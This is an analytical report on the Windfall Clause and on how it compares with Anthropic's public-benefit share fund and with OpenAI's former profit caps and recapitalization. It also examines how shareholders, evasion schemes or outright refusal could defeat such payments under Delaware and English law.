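The Fund holds Class N shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that these have the same economic rights as the Class A shares sold to the public but no votes except where the law requires them. If the Fund gives or sells shares to an unaffiliated party, they generally become Class A. A charity that received some could vote them, but it would have little influence, because a single share belonging to a company of Anthropic's seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the general vote.

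Anthropic's board decides what the Fund gives away until the board approves separate rules for governing the Fund. After that, named managers decide. 日本時事新聞 reports that the first four managers are Dario Amodei, the chief executive; Daniela Amodei, the president; Jack Clark, another co-founder; and Neil Buddy Shah.

Shah chairs the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects four of Anthropic's seven directors and is meant to have no financial interest in the company. He also runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a large health charity of the kind the Fund might well support. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders will largely run the company as long as enough of them remain, and that they and the employees can together overrule the trust.

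Most of the people who would distribute the money thus also run the company that provides it. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted a distributor that could resist improper influence and that an outsider could sue. So far no outsider can sue the Fund, although the board could still give one that right when it writes the rules.

Anthropic made the Fund a limited liability company that it wholly owns, rather than a tax-exempt charity, so that it could choose more freely how to give. It might make large donations to nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly, such as workers who lose their jobs to AI. It has said that the Fund will not use its Anthropic shares for lobbying or political giving.

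A charity would be less flexible than the LLC. An American private foundation generally has to pay out about 5% of its investment assets every year, or $3.5 billion on assets of $70.3 billion, while the LLC has no legal minimum.

### When the money leaves the shareholders

Anthropic's shareholders still indirectly own the 847 million shares because Anthropic owns all of the Fund. Under American accounting rules, a company's shares do not count as outstanding while its subsidiary holds them. If the Fund sells some of the shares and keeps the cash, Anthropic's shareholders indirectly own that cash. They give up value only when the Fund gives something away.

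If the Fund donated $10 billion of shares at $88.91 each, about 112 million shares would move to new owners, and every other shareholder's stake would shrink by about 0.6%. If it donated everything it now holds, their stakes would shrink by about 4.4%. Buyers at the listing could read about the Fund before they paid $83, so most of the expected cost probably fell on people who already owned Anthropic's shares.

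The listing is also some evidence about capital flight, since investors were evidently willing to finance a company that planned to give away part of its equity. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that the offering had closed, with 1.127 billion shares sold at $83. Zinner estimates that the company will keep about $117 billion from the offering and the private sale after fees.

It is weak evidence, however. Nobody knows what the shares would have sold for without the Fund. Google and AMD, two of the private buyers, had already agreed to provide $12.5 billion of the money in another form. Investors may also have expected the board to use its discretionary power sparingly. A binding promise of 20% of windfall profits would be a harder test.

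Keeping the Fund inside the company also exposes it to the company's debts. If Anthropic failed, its creditors could claim its ownership of the Fund. The Fund's Anthropic shares would by then be nearly worthless, so the creditors would mainly gain any cash or other investments the Fund held from earlier share sales. Zinner reports that Anthropic has roughly $900 billion in commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September. Money the Fund has already given away is much safer from creditors than money it is saving for later.

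### The founders' and employees' pledges

Anthropic says that the Fund and earlier pledges by its people together commit about 20% of its shares to the public benefit. The Fund accounts for only about a quarter of that. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the seven co-founders had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. The prospectus describes the pledges, which cover 80% of each founder's shares, as voluntary and revocable, and says that each founder decides the timing, amounts and recipients.

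About half of the employees take part in a matching programme. When an employee pledges to donate shares, the company issues Class N shares to match them. It issued 30.6 million of these shares in the first quarter of 2026 and another 28 million after the end of September. The programme cost $2.1 billion in the first nine months of the year, about 6% of the company's operating expenses. It has already cost the other shareholders more than the Fund has so far.

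The founders' gifts would not dilute anyone's stake, because the shares already exist, but the prospectus warns that charities selling large numbers of donated shares might push down the price. It also warns that decisions made for the public benefit could lower revenue, raise costs and reduce earnings per share in some periods.

### Whether anyone could enforce the plan

Anthropic argues that the Fund lets the public's share grow as the company does. Technology companies often give their executives more stock when the company's value rises, and under the Fund that stock would go to the public benefit. The design is sensible because, if AI makes Anthropic enormously valuable, a stake that rises from 5% to 15% captures more of the gain than one fixed at 5%, and the company can transfer the stock before it reports profits.

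Rao placed the pledge in the context of increasingly negative public reactions to AI. Goodwill is also one of the benefits that O'Keefe and colleagues expected from signing the Clause. Seeking goodwill doesn't make the gift less valuable to its recipients, but it does give the company more reason to announce a plan than to complete it. Three days after the announcement, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the Fund or who would receive its support. The prospectus has since named the managers, and Anthropic has promised more detail on the Fund's governance in the coming months.

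No outsider appears to have a right to make the Fund pay. The parent has moved the first 5% to a subsidiary it controls, and an owner can usually change the rules of its own LLC or close it. The board chooses whether to make each further grant, so it would break no promise by making none. Only shareholders could sue the directors for neglecting the company's public benefit purpose, and few would spend money on a lawsuit to give away more of the company.

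Anthropic could make the plan much firmer, without giving away any more shares, by transferring the 5% to an independent body and signing a contract that required the later grants whenever the share price passed a milestone. The board could then no longer stop the grants if the company needed the shares to raise money or pay staff, and a cost that is now only possible for the other shareholders would become certain. The OpenAI Foundation's warrant is closer to this arrangement because it gives a separate organisation a legal claim to more shares.

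## OpenAI's capped returns and what replaced them

OpenAI once built something close to a Windfall Clause into its investors' rights. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit that relied on donations. By 2018, according to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), its board had realised that OpenAI needed far more computing power than donations could pay for. In 2019 OpenAI created a subsidiary, OpenAI LP, which could take investors' money but limited how much each investor could get back. Anything above those limits would go to the nonprofit. In October 2025, OpenAI replaced these capped stakes with shares whose returns have no limit.

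### A ceiling of 100 times

OpenAI (2019) called the subsidiary a "capped-profit" company. Investors in its first round, including Khosla Ventures (Fortune, 2019), could receive at most 100 times what they put in. As TechCrunch pointed out, someone who invested $10 million would reach the cap after receiving $1 billion.

Suppose, for illustration, that the $10 million bought 1% of everything the company paid out over its life.

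| Company's total payouts | 1% of the total | Investor keeps | Nonprofit receives the excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $200 million | $200 million | nothing |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | nothing |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $1 billion | $9 billion |

If *I* is the sum invested, *a* the investor's fraction and *D* the total payouts, the investor receives the smaller of *aD* and 100*I*, and the nonprofit receives the rest of *aD*.

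Unlike a liquidation preference, OpenAI's cap limited what investors could gain if the company did well. Employees' returns were capped too, so the nonprofit, like common shareholders in most start-ups, would be paid last and had a claim to whatever was left.

Putting the limit in the investors' contracts avoided some of the problems a Windfall Clause would face. Investors accepted the limit when they invested, so directors never had to justify giving away money that shareholders expected to keep. The nonprofit also controlled the company, and only board members with no financial stake could vote on payouts to investors and employees. But the nonprofit's board and the investors could agree to change the terms, and OpenAI had warned in 2019 that "we may update our implementation as the world changes".

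### Lifetime returns and yearly profits

The Windfall Function depends on a company's profit in a single year, while the cap applied to the total an investor had received since investing. A company that earned $100 billion a year for 20 years and paid all of it out would never owe anything under the illustrative Function, because its annual profit would always be below 0.1% of gross world product. If its investors and employees had caps totalling $300 billion, the nonprofit would receive the remaining $1.7 trillion.

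The Function can also require payment sooner than capped returns would. A company that earned $2 trillion in its first profitable year would immediately owe a distributor about $159 billion. If its investors instead had first claim on the profits, with caps totalling $3 trillion, the nonprofit would receive nothing that year.

Once an investor reached the cap, the nonprofit took all of that investor's further returns, whereas the Function never takes more than half of an extra dollar. An investor at the cap would gain nothing from further growth, and so might prefer the company to take no more risks. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted to avoid this kind of incentive, but the incentive mattered less at OpenAI because investors did not control the company.

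Neither system requires a company to stop reinvesting. Aestas, a holding company for interests in OpenAI, warned its members on the first page of its agreement that OpenAI might never make a profit and could spend all its cash on research (Aestas, 2023). In that case, both the investors and the nonprofit would have had to wait for any payout.

### Later caps and the order of payment

The cap of 100 times applied only to the first round. Later investors negotiated their own caps, and OpenAI expected the caps to fall as the risk fell. According to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a post that collects the public evidence, Sam Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now". With a cap of six times, for example, a $10 million investment could return no more than $60 million.

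The caps may also have been due to rise. The Economist reported in 2023 that a rule change would raise the caps by 20% a year from 2025, though the post on the profit cap found no acknowledgement of this from OpenAI. At that rate, the $1 billion limit on a $10 million investment would grow to $6.2 billion after ten years and $15.4 billion after fifteen. In the long run, such a cap would limit returns only on an investment that grows by more than 20% a year.

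There is less evidence about the order of payment. In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI said only that returns above the cap would go to the nonprofit. Sacra's *OpenAI capped-profit compensation model*, an analyst's summary, puts the earliest investors and employees first, then Microsoft, which took most of its return as a share of profits, and the nonprofit last. Besides its claim to the excess, the nonprofit had a capped stake of its own, which it received in 2019 in exchange for assets it transferred to the subsidiary.

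### Investors' conditions

By 2024 OpenAI was raising far larger sums, and new investors wanted the structure changed. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, by the journalist Garrison Lovely, describes reports that investors in two successive funding rounds could demand $26.6 billion back, plus interest, if OpenAI missed deadlines for restructuring. Sherwood News reported that missing the last deadline, at the end of 2025, could have cost OpenAI $20 billion from the Japanese technology investor SoftBank.

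OpenAI's lawyers wrote in a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined to invest because the company couldn't offer ordinary shares, and that those who did invest had made their money conditional on changes to its structure.

OpenAI's first plan would also have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. That gave the attorneys general of Delaware and California a reason to intervene, because both supervise charities and OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware and headquartered in California. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity.

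After talks with both offices, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that it would keep the nonprofit in control but still remove the caps. Altman argued that the caps had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate advanced AI, but not with many successful competitors.

### What the attorneys general accepted

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, reviewed the plan for a year. Her office hired Moelis & Company, the investment bank from the Moelis case, as its independent financial adviser (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). One of her aims was fair financial treatment for the nonprofit. On 28 October 2025 she announced that she had no objection. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Fortune (2025) that his office would "not be in court opposing" the plan.

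Most of their published conditions concern control and safety. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them, as long as it keeps a special class of stock. OpenAI calls this stock Class N, which is also Anthropic's name for shares with almost no votes. The nonprofit must also approve any deemed liquidation event, so investors can't force a sale that would pay them and leave the nonprofit with nothing. On safety and security issues, the directors may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

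Not For Private Gain's *November update*, from a campaign against the restructuring, credits the attorneys general with getting the mission into the company's charter.

It is harder to assess whether the nonprofit got a fair price. When California agreed not to object, it relied partly on OpenAI's own statement that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" for the nonprofit. Neither office's announcement gave a figure for the profits the nonprofit was giving up. Their decisions also don't amount to a court ruling that the exchange was fair, and California reserved its right to act if OpenAI's information proved wrong.

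### A 26% stake and a warrant

The exchange, which OpenAI calls a recapitalization, took effect on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation holds 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion, Microsoft holds roughly 27%, and employees and other investors hold 47%. New investors can dilute all these stakes. In its statement on the new terms with Microsoft, OpenAI said Microsoft would have held 32.5% without the recent funding rounds.

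OpenAI's charter authorises about 17.9 billion common shares and 5.5 billion preferred, according to *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*, a post by an incorporation agent. OpenAI's description of all the shares as the same type of traditional stock is therefore only loosely true. If the Foundation's 26% is common stock and the preferred carries an ordinary liquidation preference, investors would be paid before the Foundation if the company were sold at a low price. The Foundation also ranked last under the caps, but it can now veto such a sale.

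The Foundation also has a warrant that will give it more shares if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, in October 2040. A tenfold rise would take growth of about 17% a year. The further the price is above that level when the warrant expires, the more shares the Foundation receives. As OpenAI describes it, only the price at the end counts, so the Foundation would receive nothing if the shares rose twelvefold by 2035 but fell to nine times their starting price by October 2040.

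As with Anthropic's milestones, selling new shares doesn't bring the target closer. OpenAI was worth $500 billion at the recapitalization, so it would have to be worth $5 trillion to reach the tenfold price with the same number of shares. If it later increased that number by half, it would have to be worth $7.5 trillion.

OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers, but its size can be roughly estimated from the Foundation's tax filing. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that the Foundation ended 2025 with $140.2 billion of equity and rights to $26.8 billion of shares. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes those rights as warrants. If the $140.2 billion of equity was a 26% stake, the $26.8 billion of shares would be about 5% of the company.

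Another 5% of a $5 trillion company would be worth $250 billion. That fits a report in The Information, quoted in Obsolete's *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*, that the Foundation could receive shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars at that valuation. However, the $26.8 billion may be an estimate of the warrant's own value. In that case, the warrant would cover more than 5%, because a right to shares that depends on a tenfold rise in the company's value is worth less than the shares themselves.

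### The old terms and the new at $1 trillion and $10 trillion

The comparison below depends on several assumptions:

- The company is worth $1 trillion or $10 trillion in October 2040, and its owners receive all of that value at once.
- It has no debts and has issued no shares since October 2025, apart from any under the warrant.
- Under the old terms, investors and employees receive everything up to their caps before the nonprofit receives anything. The nonprofit's own capped stake is left out, because its size is not public.
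- The caps total $272 billion. This is an estimate by the columnist Matt Levine, which Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, cites and considers too low.
- The warrant covers new shares equal to 5% of those already issued. The lower figure in the last row assumes that the Foundation pays ten times the 2025 price for them, and the higher figure assumes that it pays nothing.

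| | Company worth $1 trillion | Company worth $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Old terms, caps fixed at $272 billion | $728 billion | $9.73 trillion |
| Old terms, caps rising 20% a year to $4.19 trillion | nothing | $5.81 trillion |
| New terms | $260 billion | $2.78 trillion to $2.95 trillion |

With fixed caps, the nonprofit does better under the new terms only if the company is worth less than about $368 billion, which is less than it was worth on the day of the exchange. If the caps rose by 20% a year for fifteen years, the nonprofit does better under the new terms up to a company value of nearly $6 trillion. If the company is worth $1 trillion, whether the nonprofit made a bad bargain therefore depends heavily on a yearly increase that OpenAI never publicly confirmed.

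The total of the investors' caps matters in the same way. If later funding rounds had raised that total to $1 trillion, and the caps did not increase each year, the nonprofit would have received nothing from a $1 trillion company and $9 trillion from a $10 trillion one.

At $10 trillion, the nonprofit gets less under the new terms in every version. It loses roughly $3 trillion if the caps rose and nearly $7 trillion if they stayed at $272 billion. The nonprofit loses the most from the new terms in the outcomes the Windfall Clause is meant for.

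### Whether the nonprofit had to give up the caps

OpenAI's main argument is that it would otherwise have fallen behind. In its 2025 letter, it pointed out that Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion that year and Google $75 billion, while OpenAI was asking investors to accept an unfamiliar kind of interest. The Aestas agreement supports part of that complaint, since members needed the company's consent to sell and had no right to have it buy them out if they left. But OpenAI could have made its interests simpler and easier to sell without removing the limit on returns.

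Lovely replies that the caps matter only if OpenAI does extremely well, so investors would hardly have fought to remove them unless they thought it might. Luigi Zingales, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, argues that a cap of 100 times the investment does not really hinder fundraising. His argument is convincing for the first round, but much less so for later investors with single-digit caps. Someone who bought in at a valuation of $500 billion with a cap of six times would gain nothing from growth beyond $3 trillion.

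Mowshowitz argues that even if OpenAI needed to offer new investors uncapped shares, it did not have to lift the caps for those who had invested years earlier on the original terms. This seems the most damaging objection, because OpenAI explains in its letter why new investors wanted ordinary shares but says little about why earlier ones should receive them. One practical answer is that Microsoft, an earlier investor, could have blocked the restructuring, so OpenAI had to offer it something.

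The threat of refunds gave investors less leverage, because those who had bought in at much lower valuations would have received less than their stakes were worth if they took back only what they paid plus interest. SoftBank had more leverage because it could withhold money it had not yet paid. It approved its remaining $22.5 billion only days before OpenAI completed the restructuring.

Mowshowitz estimates that the nonprofit lost more than $250 billion, and perhaps over $500 billion. Those figures are hard to reconcile with the company's $500 billion valuation at the time, which Mowshowitz accepts included the nonprofit's share. For the nonprofit to lose $250 billion and still hold $130 billion, its share must previously have been worth $380 billion, or 76% of the valuation. It could have lost $500 billion only if the company was worth more than investors were paying.

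The Foundation did gain assets it can use now. Its board chair, Bret Taylor, said it has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives", meaning before AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Under the caps, it might have waited decades for its first payment. It began 2025 with about $14 million and ended the year with assets of $167 billion, more than any other American charity.

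The Foundation has so far spent little of this money. It gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025, and ifeng.com (凤凰网) reports that it approved $1 billion of grants in the eight months to December 2026, which is 0.6% of its assets at the end of 2025. Early access to money is a good reason to accept a smaller share only if the Foundation uses that access.

### Since the recapitalization

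Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later left its board, tried to undo the change in court. His lawyers argued that his $38 million in donations had created a charitable trust, and that OpenAI broke it by turning to profit, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. He lost in 2026. His claim concerned the purpose of his gifts, so the verdict did not settle whether 26% was a fair price for the nonprofit's rights.

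OpenAI then filed confidentially for a stock-market listing, as Grinstein (2026) reported in June in *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO*. Selling new shares would dilute the Foundation's stake. If OpenAI raised $100 billion at a value of $900 billion before the sale, the Foundation's 26% would fall to 23.4%, worth $234 billion. A listing would also make OpenAI's shares easier to sell.

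OpenAI has supported sharing AI wealth through the state, both with the public wealth fund that the Sanders bill cites and with Altman's plan for the Treasury to hold 5% stakes in AI companies. Those stakes have been valued at $800 billion, which implies that the companies are worth $16 trillion in total. If OpenAI issued new shares to provide its 5%, the Foundation's stake would fall from 26% to 24.7%.

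The Treasury would receive its shares whether or not any company earned a windfall, so the public would not have to wait for investors to reach a cap. But under Altman's plan the government would sell all its shares within ten years, so it would own none if the largest profits came later, and the money would go to one country. Under the 2019 caps, profits above the cap would have belonged to a nonprofit whose mission covers all of humanity, however late those profits came.

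## Whether the payment could be blocked, avoided or refused

The nonprofit and the investors agreed to end OpenAI's caps. A Windfall Clause could also fail against the distributor's wishes. A shareholder might persuade a court to block the payment, the company might rearrange its business so that it owed nothing, or it might refuse to pay.

### A shareholder's lawsuit

Suppose a company owes the distributor $488 billion, and a shareholder asks the Delaware Court of Chancery for an injunction forbidding the payment. The shareholder would have to win the legal argument and show that the payment would cause harm that money could not repair and that stopping it would be fair to everyone affected. O'Keefe and colleagues expect the shareholder to lose the legal argument, because the directors could properly have judged the promise worthwhile when they signed it.

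The loss of a known sum of money is not normally irreparable. But according to a 1964 Delaware decision, courts will stop a threatened breach of directors' duties, apparently even when money could compensate for it. The case might then depend on fairness, and the distributor could argue that it had a contractual right to the money and had done nothing wrong.

O'Keefe and colleagues' main precedent is a 2012 case about the energy company El Paso, which had agreed to merge with Kinder Morgan and not to look for other buyers. El Paso's shareholders asked the court to let the company look anyway, and to hold Kinder Morgan to the merger if no better offer came. The court thought the shareholders would probably prove their case and suffer irreparable harm, but it refused because Kinder Morgan had never agreed to those terms.

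Two differences make the precedent less helpful to the distributor. El Paso's shareholders wanted to rewrite a deal and force the other side to complete it, whereas a shareholder fighting a windfall payment would only ask the company not to pay. Kinder Morgan was also offering to pay, and courts protect innocent buyers partly because they have given something of value. A distributor that gave only publicity looks more like someone receiving a gift.

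Courts have also overridden contracts when the other party was partly to blame. In the 1985 takeover fight over Revlon, a cosmetics company, the Court of Chancery suspended a friendly bidder's rights to buy some of Revlon's assets and collect a fee, because Revlon and the bidder had used those rights to shut out a rival. A distributor might similarly lose its protection if its managers had helped the directors hide a conflict of interest or the promise's likely cost. It would be safer if it had its own lawyers and real duties under the contract.

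The distributor should also take part in any lawsuit over the payment, since a company that regretted its promise might not defend the payment vigorously. Delaware courts generally refuse injunctions that would affect the rights of people who are not parties to the case.

### Three years from signing

Shareholders normally have three years to sue over a breach of directors' duties. *Kahn v. Seaboard* (1993) concerned a ten-year contract for the hire of seven ships, which Seaboard had signed in 1986. Shareholders sued in 1990 and argued that each payment was a new wrong. The Court of Chancery held that any wrong had happened when Seaboard took on the commitment, and that the payments that followed were "legal obligations, not wrongs". On that reasoning, shareholders would normally have until 2029 to challenge a Clause signed in 2026, so a challenge brought in 2060 would be too late.

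O'Keefe and colleagues could rely only on a lower court's decision on this point, but the Delaware Supreme Court has since taken the same view in the Moelis case. The Court of Chancery had treated the Moelis agreement as a continuing wrong, so that no delay in suing was unreasonable (Debevoise, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery's Ruling in Moelis*, 2026). The Supreme Court held that later events under the agreement did not restart the three-year period for suing (JD Supra, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis Decision*).

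The time limit is now a strong defence, but it has some gaps. Judges give it great weight but can depart from it in unusual circumstances, such as a $488 billion gift. They can also suspend it while directors conceal what they have done. The Moelis agreement was public from the time the company listed on the stock market, so a company that signed a Clause in secret would have a weaker defence than one that published it. The limit also does not protect a promise that is void from the start.

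The protection also covers only what the contract requires. Nobody in the Seaboard case claimed that the company had paid more than it owed. If a board paid $500 billion to settle a dispute over a $488 billion debt, shareholders would have three years to challenge the extra $12 billion.

The greatest weakness is that the windfall might come while shareholders can still sue over the decision to sign the clause. If a company signed in 2026 and earned a windfall in 2028, its shareholders could still bring that lawsuit and would have a strong incentive to do so.

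People who buy shares after a company signs the clause are in a weaker position to challenge it. In Delaware, a shareholder who sues on the company's behalf must generally have owned shares when the wrong occurred. A commenter on *FHI Report*, a forum post that summarises the proposal, also argues that anyone who buys shares after a public promise does so knowing about it.

### Moving the profits elsewhere

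American companies used to cut their tax bills by leaving profits in foreign subsidiaries, because the tax was not due until the money was brought back to the United States. The Clause counts subsidiaries' profits, so leaving profits there would not reduce the payment. O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest that the parent company sign, so that profits can't be moved up to an owner that the Clause doesn't bind.

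Companies that the signatory does not control are harder to cover. Suppose gross world product is $120 trillion and a signatory is about to earn $3 trillion a year, on which it would owe $371 billion. It sets up a new company, gives that company's shares to its own shareholders, and licenses its technology to the new company for $1.2 trillion a year. The signatory now earns $1.2 trillion and owes $10.8 billion. The new company, which never signed the clause, earns the other $1.8 trillion. The shareholders, who own both companies, save $360 billion a year.

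A term that applies to businesses "under the same control" would not cover this arrangement if no single shareholder controls both companies. A ban on exclusive licences would not cover it either if the licence were not exclusive. To cover it, the contract would have to require any company that received the AI business, or the right to use its main technology, to take on the promise if the signatory's shareholders also owned a large part of that company.

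Ordinary cash dividends don't reduce pre-tax profit, so a company that paid them would still owe the windfall payment but might no longer have the cash. Delaware requires dividends to come from surplus, which gives some protection once the windfall debt exists. Before then, the promise is only a possible future debt. The commenter on *FHI Report* thinks that under international accounting rules, a company might not have to disclose the promise while a windfall remained a remote possibility. The promise would therefore hardly reduce surplus, and a signatory could give its AI business to its shareholders years before the windfall.

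English companies can pay dividends only out of profits. John Bridge's *England & Wales & Windfalls*, an analysis of the Clause under English law, concludes that companies are very unlikely to avoid the payment by paying dividends. That is too confident, because the rule limits the source of dividends but does not give the distributor priority over shareholders. An English contract would need a term giving the distributor that priority.

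### Selling the technology

A signatory might sell its technology to a buyer that had not signed. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that this would leave the signatory's shareholders worse off unless the buyer paid at least what the technology was worth to the signatory. In their example, the Clause takes two-thirds of the value and the shareholders keep one-third. If the technology is worth $9 trillion, the shareholders can expect $3 trillion if the company keeps it. A sale for $8 trillion would leave them only $2.67 trillion, because the price counts as profit and the Clause takes two-thirds of it too.

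The argument assumes that the company receives the price. The table shows what happens with a price of $6 trillion.

| | Shareholders | Distributor |
|---|---|---|
| The company keeps the technology | $3 trillion | $6 trillion |
| A buyer pays the company | $2 trillion | $4 trillion |
| A buyer pays the shareholders directly | $6 trillion | nothing |

In the last row, the shareholders double their money by selling the technology for two-thirds of its value. But the buyer would pay that much only if it could use the technology free of the Clause, and just buying the company's shares would not free the technology from the Clause.

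Bridge describes a sale that comes closer to avoiding the payment. Suppose a large shareholder privately thinks that one division has an 80% chance of producing a windfall, while everyone else values it at $50 billion. The company sells the division to a buyer not bound by the clause for $50 billion of the buyer's shares, and passes those shares on to its own shareholders. The sale adds at most $50 billion to the company's profit. If the company has little other profit that year and gross world product is $120 trillion, it owes nothing. If the windfall then arrives, the shareholders benefit through their shares in the buyer.

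O'Keefe and colleagues say that directors who sold too cheaply would breach their duties. But those duties protect the shareholders, who gain from this sale at the distributor's expense.

The distributor could accuse the company of bad faith. American law implies a duty of good faith into every contract, but English courts rarely imply one and have tended to read even written good-faith terms narrowly. Bridge reports that the Court of Appeal considered a written good-faith term only once in the preceding decade, and applied it to only two parts of the contract. English courts can also reverse a sale meant to put assets beyond creditors' reach, but only if the company received significantly less than the assets were worth, so the distributor would have to prove that a division everyone valued at $50 billion was worth trillions.

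Bridge therefore recommends stating the Clause's purpose at the start of the contract and banning specific kinds of evasion. One suggested term would make the company give a day's notice before exchanging rights in its technology for shares, so that the distributor could seek an injunction. The notice matters because once an honest buyer has the technology, an English court will not normally order the company to break its contract with that buyer. A day is very short for a dispute of this size, and a month would be more useful.

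### Competition law

A company might also welcome a regulator cancelling the Clause. British competition law voids any agreement or coordinated practice that distorts trade, and it can apply when a company uses public announcements to tell competitors how it will behave. If several AI companies signed and urged others to join, the Competition and Markets Authority could conclude that they were coordinating to invest less.

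Bridge thinks this unlikely but points out that a signatory might not fight the decision. The fine can be as much as 10% of worldwide turnover. For a company with sales of $10 trillion, that would be $1 trillion, or about two years of payments at $488 billion a year. Paying the fine once would cost the company far less than making the payments indefinitely.

Suggested precautions include asking the regulator for an opinion in advance and limiting publicity for the Clause. Keeping quiet would earn a company less goodwill, which is largely why it signs, and would delay the time limit on shareholders' lawsuits, which starts at publication. A company could publish the contract without campaigning for its competitors to sign, which would preserve the defence against its shareholders but earn it less praise.

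### Refusing to pay

A company that wanted to refuse payment might first argue that a promised gift does not bind it. American courts usually enforce promises to charities, though they might award less than the amount promised. On that concern, O'Keefe and colleagues cite a 1902 California case in which the court enforced a promise of $2,000 in full, although the other side had spent only $1,505 in reliance on it.

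English law is stricter. A promise to make a gift is binding only if the company makes it in a deed, a document that meets certain formal requirements. If the distributor gives something in return, an ordinary contract is enough. Even a small payment would do, because the courts don't ask whether the exchange was fair.

Bridge's more serious concern is what a court would order after a breach. The usual remedy is damages, which should put the distributor in the position it would have been in if the company had kept its promise. English courts can award damages for a lost chance, but not if the chance is mere "remote speculation". A judge might well see a future windfall that way, especially if the distributor had no access to the company's research.

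The alternative to damages is specific performance, an order to do what the contract requires. English courts do not grant it for a promised gift, even one made by deed. They may also refuse it for a promise of money because they consider damages adequate. The court could then award the distributor damages close to zero, despite having considered damages adequate in principle.

Bridge concludes that a company that cared only about money would usually break its promise. Let *C* be the payment it owes, *p* its probability of losing in court, *F* the legal costs it must pay if it loses, and *R* every other cost of refusing, such as damage to its reputation. Refusing is cheaper when:

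*p*(*C* + *F*) + *R* < *C*

If *C* is $488 billion, *F* is $1 billion and *R* is zero, refusing is cheaper on average than paying unless *p* is above about 99.8%. A company that loses pays what it already owed plus the legal costs, so it risks $1 billion for a chance to keep $488 billion. The table shows how large the other costs would have to be for refusing to cost more on average than paying.

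| Chance that the company loses in court | Other costs needed to deter it |
|---|---|
| 50% | $243.5 billion |
| 90% | $47.9 billion |
| 99% | $3.9 billion |

The formula also ignores what the company gains by delaying payment. If the contract charged 5% interest on late payments and the company could earn 15% on its money, each year of delay would be worth about $49 billion to the company, even if it was certain to lose the case. A high interest rate would remove the incentive to delay, though English courts can strike out a rate so high that it amounts to a penalty.

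### What a refusal would cost the company

The other costs could be very large. If a company earned $5 trillion a year before tax and investors valued it at ten times that profit, it would be worth $50 trillion. A 1% fall in its value would cost shareholders $500 billion, more than the year's payment.

However, a company willing to refuse one payment would probably hope to avoid the rest too. At a discount rate of 10%, payments of $488 billion a year forever are worth about $4.9 trillion. If the company had a 50% chance of winning, refusing them all would be worth about $2.4 trillion, so the other costs of refusing would have to reach nearly 5% of the company's value to deter it.

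The political consequences of breaking the promise could be that costly. If it made governments five percentage points more likely to seize the company without compensation, the expected loss would be $2.5 trillion. Employees who had joined partly because of the promise might leave, and lenders and business partners might demand stricter terms. Bridge acknowledges that a simple comparison of legal risks omits such costs.

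The consequences of refusing to pay could be small. Customers of a company that dominates AI may have no other supplier to switch to. A government might even prefer the company to refuse, because money that stayed in the country would be easier to tax than money sent to a distributor that spends it around the world.

### Before and after the windfall

Bridge's argument about speculative losses applies mainly to a company that breaks its promise before it earns a windfall. Suppose the company knows that it has a 10% chance of a windfall in six years, which makes the promise worth $303 billion by the earlier estimate. If a judge puts the chance at 1%, damages will be only $30.3 billion. Even with a 99% chance of losing and $1 billion of legal costs, the company would expect to pay about $31 billion to escape a $303 billion promise. If the judge dismissed the windfall as speculation, the company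 would pay little more than its legal costs.

Once the company has earned the profits, the distributor no longer has to prove that a windfall was likely. It can calculate the debt from the company's accounts, the GWP figure and the Windfall Function. In England it can sue for the agreed sum without proving a loss. Bridge accepts that courts would have little reason to doubt a windfall that had already happened. The formula still applies, but the company's chance of winning should be much smaller, and the award should be the full debt.

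If a company announced before the windfall that it would never pay, the distributor might do best to wait. Under English law, the distributor can often keep the contract alive and sue when the money falls due, instead of asking a judge to value an uncertain future payment. Waiting would not help if the company had sold its technology before the breakthrough, because it might then never earn a windfall, which makes such a sale the most dangerous breach.

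The distributor normally has three years to sue for breach of contract in Delaware and six years in England (twelve if the promise is in a deed). Delaware lets the parties to a large written contract choose a period of up to 20 years, which would be sensible here because the distributor might discover a sale made to avoid the payment long after it happened.

### Bridge's remedies

Bridge suggests that experts chosen in advance, rather than a judge, estimate the damages. English courts rarely overturn such experts' decisions. But the company would want sceptics on the panel, specialists disagree widely about the future of AI, and the company would know more about its own prospects than any expert.

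Another suggestion is for both sides to state in the contract that a windfall is not remote speculation, so that the company could not later argue that it was. Bridge thinks English courts would more likely than not refuse to enforce this statement, because it could lead to enormous damages for breaking a promise that might never have cost anything. The statement would also embarrass the directors, who may have told shareholders that the promise was cheap because a windfall was unlikely.

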